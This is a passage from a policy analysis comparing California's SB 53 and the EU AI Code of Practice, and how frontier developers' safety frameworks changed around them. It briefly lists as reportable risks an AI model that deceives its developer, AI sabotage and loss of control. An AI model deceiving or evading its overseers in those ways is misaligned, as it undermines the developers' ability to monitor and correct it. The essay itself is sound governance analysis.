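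OpenAI's complaint about duplication was reasonable, since a company has to describe much the same safety work to two authorities. OpenAI could have dealt with this by asking California only to accept a framework written for the AI Office, as long as the framework covered the state's ten subjects and the developer published it. The Attorney General could then have enforced that framework like any other.

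### The federal equivalence clause

SB 53 as signed lets developers follow some federal standards in place of California's incident reporting requirement, but the clause is much narrower than the one OpenAI wanted. The text from the California Legislature allows the Office of Emergency Services to designate "federal laws, regulations, or guidance documents" whose standards for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that a developer that follows a designated standard doesn't have to report these incidents to the state office.

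SB 53's provision on compliance with federal rules covers only incident reporting. No federal rule designated under it would excuse a developer from publishing its framework or its transparency reports. Some summaries could lead readers to think the exemption is general. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), for example, describes a "safe harbor" for developers that comply with federal rules at least as rigorous as "the standards under SB 53".

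OpenAI may have influenced the clause. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection included nothing like it in its July summary of the bill's reporting rules. The clause does appear after the September amendments, and OpenAI sent its letter before those amendments. But the letter asked California to accept companies' agreements with a federal agency, while the clause covers laws, regulations and guidance documents. The committee also didn't list the clause among its concessions. A simpler explanation is that lawmakers expected Congress to act at some point. California gave up little by deferring to federal rules when none existed.

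The omission of foreign rules is more informative. By September the legislature was adding a clause on equivalent standards, and a leading developer had publicly named the Code, in a letter to the governor, as one that California should accept. Adding three or four words to the clause would have let the office designate the Code, at least for incidents. Some legislators may not have read the letter, but it would be surprising if the legislators who wrote the bill hadn't. Their decision to leave out foreign rules counts against any theory in which large developers could get what they asked for.

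### Evidence against steering

Some companies opposed these rules to the end, which would be surprising if they had designed them. Meta refused to sign the Code even after the drafters relaxed it. The committee still listed the trade groups as opponents of SB 53 after the legislature narrowed the bill in 13 ways. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman was among those who pledged more than $100 million to fight state regulation, according to *The Safe Harbor Trap*.

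A company's public opposition may not show what it really thinks of a rule, though. Nemitz and Oueslati say that companies habitually complain first and comply later. Google once claimed that it couldn't handle Europeans' requests to remove search results about themselves, but it now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. Meta's refusal to sign the Code may not have been a judgement on the text either. By Nemitz and Oueslati's account, Meta announced its refusal in February 2025, months before there was a final version, and American companies were using such refusals to show support for their own government.

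The duties that survived are firmer evidence. Under the Code, developers give a regulator their unredacted frameworks, samples of test results, and reports on serious incidents within days. SB 53 also requires them to report incidents and to send the state summaries of risks from unreleased models. The companies' own policies of 2023 and 2024 did not go as far. If the companies were trying to limit the law to what they already did, they only partly succeeded.

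Developers also won different concessions in the EU and California. The EU narrowed what signatories must publish but kept the five-day deadline for reporting stolen weights. California kept its publication requirement but dropped the requirement to report thefts that had harmed no one. Companies working from a common plan would presumably have pressed for the same exemptions in both places and wanted each regime to recognise the other. The record looks more like separate campaigns, each opposing provisions in the local draft.

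### When a promise becomes enforceable

Even a law that copies company practice can change a company's legal position. Before 2026, a developer that broke its own safety policy risked embarrassment. In California, a large developer that does so now breaks the law, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty. Large developers that had made no safety commitments must now also write a framework and follow it.

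Employees also gain. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that because the requirements are legally binding, a company that ignores them violates California law, so whistleblower protections apply. An engineer who reported a skipped safety test in 2024 might have been reporting only a breach of company policy.

How useful this is depends on what the developer promised. If a developer wrote a Seoul commitment into its framework and then broke it, the state could sue, unless the developer had first published a weaker version of the framework.

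This is the main objection that Americans for Responsible Innovation raises in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) to using California's law as a national model. The group prefers the original RAISE Act, which required reasonable protections and barred releases that posed unreasonable risks, whatever the developer's own policy said. The group would also let federal agencies set binding standards, but it suggests that these could start from "industry best practices emerging from industry commitments". Even a critic of SB 53 would thus accept what companies already do as a starting point, though an agency, rather than the company, would decide when the standard could change.

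The Code could also become enforceable in the United States through negligence lawsuits. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that American judges may come to treat it as the standard of reasonable care, so a developer that ignored it and caused harm could be sued and face punitive damages. Both support the Code, and they cite no case for this prediction. If a court accepted the argument, the Code would bind developers in California and New York even on points that neither legislature adopted, including the decision to release a dangerous model.

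## Whether developers' safety documents changed

Developers' safety policies can help test both explanations. If the laws only recorded what leading developers already did, those policies should have changed little when the duties took effect, in August 2025 in the EU and in January 2026 in California. If the Code instead changed what they did, developers should have added passages that follow its wording and applied them to their models everywhere. Or a developer might have added only what California requires, such as reports on internal use.

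The number of companies with a public framework didn't change. A March 2025 comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, covered twelve companies' policies. The December edition, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), also covered twelve, four months after the EU duties began.

### A template for both regimes

METR also publishes a template that a developer could adapt as its own framework. The first version, from April 2025, followed the Code's third draft, and the August version followed the final text. In November METR added California's requirements. That version, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), uses four colours to show where each passage comes from. One marks the contents that the Code lists for a framework or that the AI Act requires, another marks the general account of risk assessment and mitigation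 that the Code also asks for, a third marks material from SB 53, and the fourth marks METR's examples, best practices and subjects that a framework needn't include.

METR's template shows how much a document written for the Code has to change to comply with California's SB 53. It can't show which law influenced developers, because METR started from the Code. The text on several subjects barely changes, and METR notes that SB 53 also requires the passages on capability thresholds, incident response and updating the framework. Most of the new text covers subjects on which SB 53's requirements differ from the Code's.

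| Subject | August version, written for the Code | November version, with SB 53 added |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Summaries of the framework and model reports | The framework and reports themselves, with an explanation of each redaction |
| Internal use | Part of the general risk assessment | A separate report every three months |
| Incidents | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days | Also a 24-hour warning of imminent danger, and 15 days for a model that deceives its developer |
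| Outside standards | No separate list | A list of the standards and industry practices the developer follows |
| Basic facts about a model | The Code's model description | Also the release date, languages, output modalities and restrictions on use |
| Whistleblowers | Yearly notice of the company's policy, and no retaliation | Also an anonymous channel, monthly updates to the person who reported, and quarterly briefings for directors |

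The longest addition concerns internal use. SB 53 requires developers to summarise their assessments but doesn't specify what the assessments must contain, so METR supplied an outline. It covers which staff can use an unreleased model, how much computing goes to projects kept secret within the company, and what worrying behaviour staff have seen. Much of the outline draws on METR's earlier work and on a 2025 Anthropic report about sabotage risks.

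Under SB 53's clause on "international standards," METR's template also lists the AI Act and the Code among the standards that its imaginary developer follows. METR's reading that the clause can include the Code isn't evidence of what the legislature meant, but real developers could copy the template's wording.

Where the two laws differ, the template mostly combines their requirements and has its imaginary developer follow the combined set with both regulators. The developer sends its quarterly reports on internal use to the AI Office as well as to California, although the Code doesn't require them. It also tells California about incidents that are reportable only under the Code. Bradford's theory predicts that a company might behave this way.

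A real company has reasons to be more careful. If it copied the Code's rule against releasing a model with unacceptable risks into its Californian framework, the state's Attorney General could enforce that rule. Using a single document would also make public much of what the AI Office otherwise receives in confidence. METR warns that its template may not fully comply with either law, and says it would recommend something different if there were no legal requirements.

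*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), is a narrower attempt at a common document. It proposes one format for internal-use reports under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Code. The guide treats all three as requiring such reports, but that description fits the state laws better than the Code, which covers internal use as one part of the Model Report.

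### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain in detail how it would comply with SB 53. Anthropic's announcement said the company would use the document for "SB 53 and other regulatory requirements". It also said the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main safety document since 2023, would remain voluntary and could go beyond the law or differ from it.

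The announcement doesn't mention the Code, which Anthropic had signed. The phrase "other regulatory requirements" could include it, but the announcement's list of risks gives reason to doubt that. The list covers cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control, but not harmful manipulation, for which the Code requires risk tiers. Either the list is incomplete, or Anthropic needs another document for the AI Office.

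Anthropic described much of the new framework as an evolution of practices it had followed for years. That supports the view that SB 53 recorded existing practice, although the company was also campaigning for a similar federal law and had an interest in presenting the rules as achievable. Some outside evidence also supports this view. When Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored companies' commitments in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they chose Anthropic's voluntary policy over the new framework because they found it more comprehensive. If they are right, SB 53 led Anthropic to write a second, less comprehensive document instead of expanding the first.

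In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3 of the voluntary policy, which dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Two months earlier, the company had praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic explained its reasons for the change publicly and at length. The change still shows a limit of the law. California requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes under SB 53, and Anthropic had said that its voluntary policy was a separate document. Unless the compliance framework repeats the promise to pause, the state probably couldn't have enforced it, though the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could still apply to the voluntary policy.

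The revision is also evidence against the idea that the Code now sets developers' policies worldwide. As a signatory, Anthropic must still hold back a model whose risks it judges unacceptable, but it removed a similar commitment from the policy it presents to everyone else.

### Google, xAI, OpenAI and Meta

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, compared company policies with the Code's measures. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares decision-making and oversight, and *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares safeguards. Both cover Chinese as well as American companies, so the Code was being used to assess developers outside Europe, even those that hadn't adopted it.

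When the comparison was made, OpenAI's policy dated from April 2025 and Anthropic's from May, before the Code was final. Both companies had signed the Code, but neither had revised its main public policy in the three months since the EU duties began. This may be because the Code called for little that was new, or because the companies put the new material into documents for the AI Office.

xAI and Google DeepMind did publish new versions, on 20 August and 22 September 2025. Stelling and colleagues compared each with its predecessor and found that several commitments had become weaker or vaguer.

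| Developer and subject | Earlier version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI: outside testing | Outside specialists test the safeguards | xAI may show them unredacted documents |
| xAI: law enforcement | xAI notifies the police immediately | xAI may notify the police |
| Google DeepMind: threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Substantial acceleration, such as twice the rate of 2020–2024 | Substantial acceleration compared with historical rates |
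| Google DeepMind: safety cases | Google will update them after further tests and new analysis of threats | Google may update them if monitoring after release makes it necessary |
| Google DeepMind: oversight | Names three internal councils | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |

Both companies had signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which normally requires outside evaluation of new models, but xAI weakened its public promise on outside testing 18 days after the EU duties took effect. Neither explanation predicts this, because the documents should have stayed much the same if the laws only recorded existing practice, and become stricter if the Code was changing that practice.

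Google's new version also lets the company justify releasing a model by arguing that it adds only marginally to the risk already posed by competitors' models. The Code lets developers compare a new model with an earlier one, but only to shorten the assessment when the new model is no more dangerous.

The best evidence for the Code's influence is also in Google's September version. Stelling and colleagues found that Google was the only one of the twelve developers to cover all four risk areas they looked for, including "harmful manipulation". The Code uses the same name for that risk, which makes its influence plausible but doesn't prove it. The researchers compared the two versions and quoted earlier thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and AI research but none for manipulation, so the category appears to be new. Google put it in its general policy rather than in a document for Europe alone.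 However, Google could have thought of the subject without the Code, because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had made persuasion a risk category in 2023.

It is unclear why the other commitments became weaker, and Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes. Developers have less reason to write precise promises once a state can enforce them, but xAI's revision came before California's legislature passed SB 53. Competition is another possible cause, and a company may also have learned that it had chosen an earlier threshold badly. Stelling and colleagues also point out that a developer can simplify its public text while keeping or even strengthening its internal practice.

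Meta is a useful comparison because it refused to sign the Code but is probably subject to SB 53. In July 2025 its policy was called the "Frontier AI Framework", according to the Future of Life Institute. California's legislature adopted the same term two months later, which strengthens the case that it took the name from developers rather than the EU. Meta has since renamed the document. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* lists internal deployment among the planned uses that Meta outlines when anticipating a model's risks. SB 53 is a more likely legal reason for this than the Code, which Meta rejected, but Meta may have included internal deployment simply because it recognised the risk.

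### How much the frameworks promised

The scoring study by Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI helps to show how far companies' public commitments were from the Code. It is separate from Stelling's earlier comparison of company practice with the Code's third draft. The researchers assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They divided the criteria into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent, and gave firm commitments higher scores than phrases such as "we may consider".

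Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33, and Cohere scored lowest at 8. The median was 18. A company that combined the best existing provision for each criterion would have scored 54, so much of the shortfall came from companies not adopting commitments that a competitor had already made.

The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and a low score doesn't mean that a company broke the law. But several of the gaps concern things that the Code requires:

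- The Code tells signatories to look for systemic risks beyond the four it names. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on finding previously unknown risks, and none scored above 10 per cent.
- Risk tiers under the Code must be measurable. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept in terms that outsiders could check.
- The Code requires signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning and monitoring risks, and for providing assurance that the process works. Only Anthropic had a clearly described risk officer, and it was uncertain how independent that officer was.
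- METR's template, which follows the Code closely, stops a developer from delaying outside evaluators' publications for more than 30 business days in most cases. None of the twelve companies promised not to suppress such findings.

At least six of the twelve developers had signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter. The gaps between the developers' frameworks and the Code are evidence that the Code did more than record existing practice, since its commitments on governance and the search for new risks went beyond what most developers had publicly promised. The gaps are weaker evidence that the Code failed to influence developers, because some of the frameworks predate its final version.

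Companies did much better on having a defined procedure for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50 per cent. This fits the view that the Code's rule on release decisions grew out of developers' own policies and the Seoul commitments. Even so, most companies kept considerable discretion over whether to pause.

SB 53 asks mainly for descriptions, so a developer could comply with it and still score badly.

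The scores have weaknesses. Stelling and colleagues measured whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could score some passages differently. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Other assessments rank some firms differently. Stelling and colleagues placed Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while the website AI Lab Watch, which considers more than frameworks, gave Google 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

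A company might not do what its safety documents promise. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. Since January 2026, California law has prohibited large developers from doing this.

### What the public documents leave out

The most important evidence about the Code is in the confidential frameworks and Model Reports that signatories send to the AI Office. A developer could have followed the Code closely in a document that only the company and the Office have read.

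Mistral AI, a French company that signed the whole Code, had promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, but Stelling and colleagues list it among six companies that hadn't done so. If Mistral has a model with systemic risk, the AI Office should have its framework, but the public can't compare that document with other companies' frameworks. The unchanged policies of OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore weak evidence that the Code changed nothing, but stronger evidence that it did little to change what developers tell the public.

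Comparing documents also cannot reveal changes in testing or security, where a de facto Brussels effect is most likely. A company might run an extra test on every model because of the Code without changing its written policy.

Developers may change their safety documents for reasons other than the law. Internal use, for example, became more dangerous as models improved. According to IAPS, Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. A responsible developer might have begun reporting on internal use after that even without SB 53.

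Later comparisons may have better evidence. In 2025, xAI and Google could revise their policies without explaining why. SB 53 now requires large developers to publicly justify any material change to their frameworks, so outsiders will at least be able to check whether developers cite EU rules, California rules or neither as a reason.
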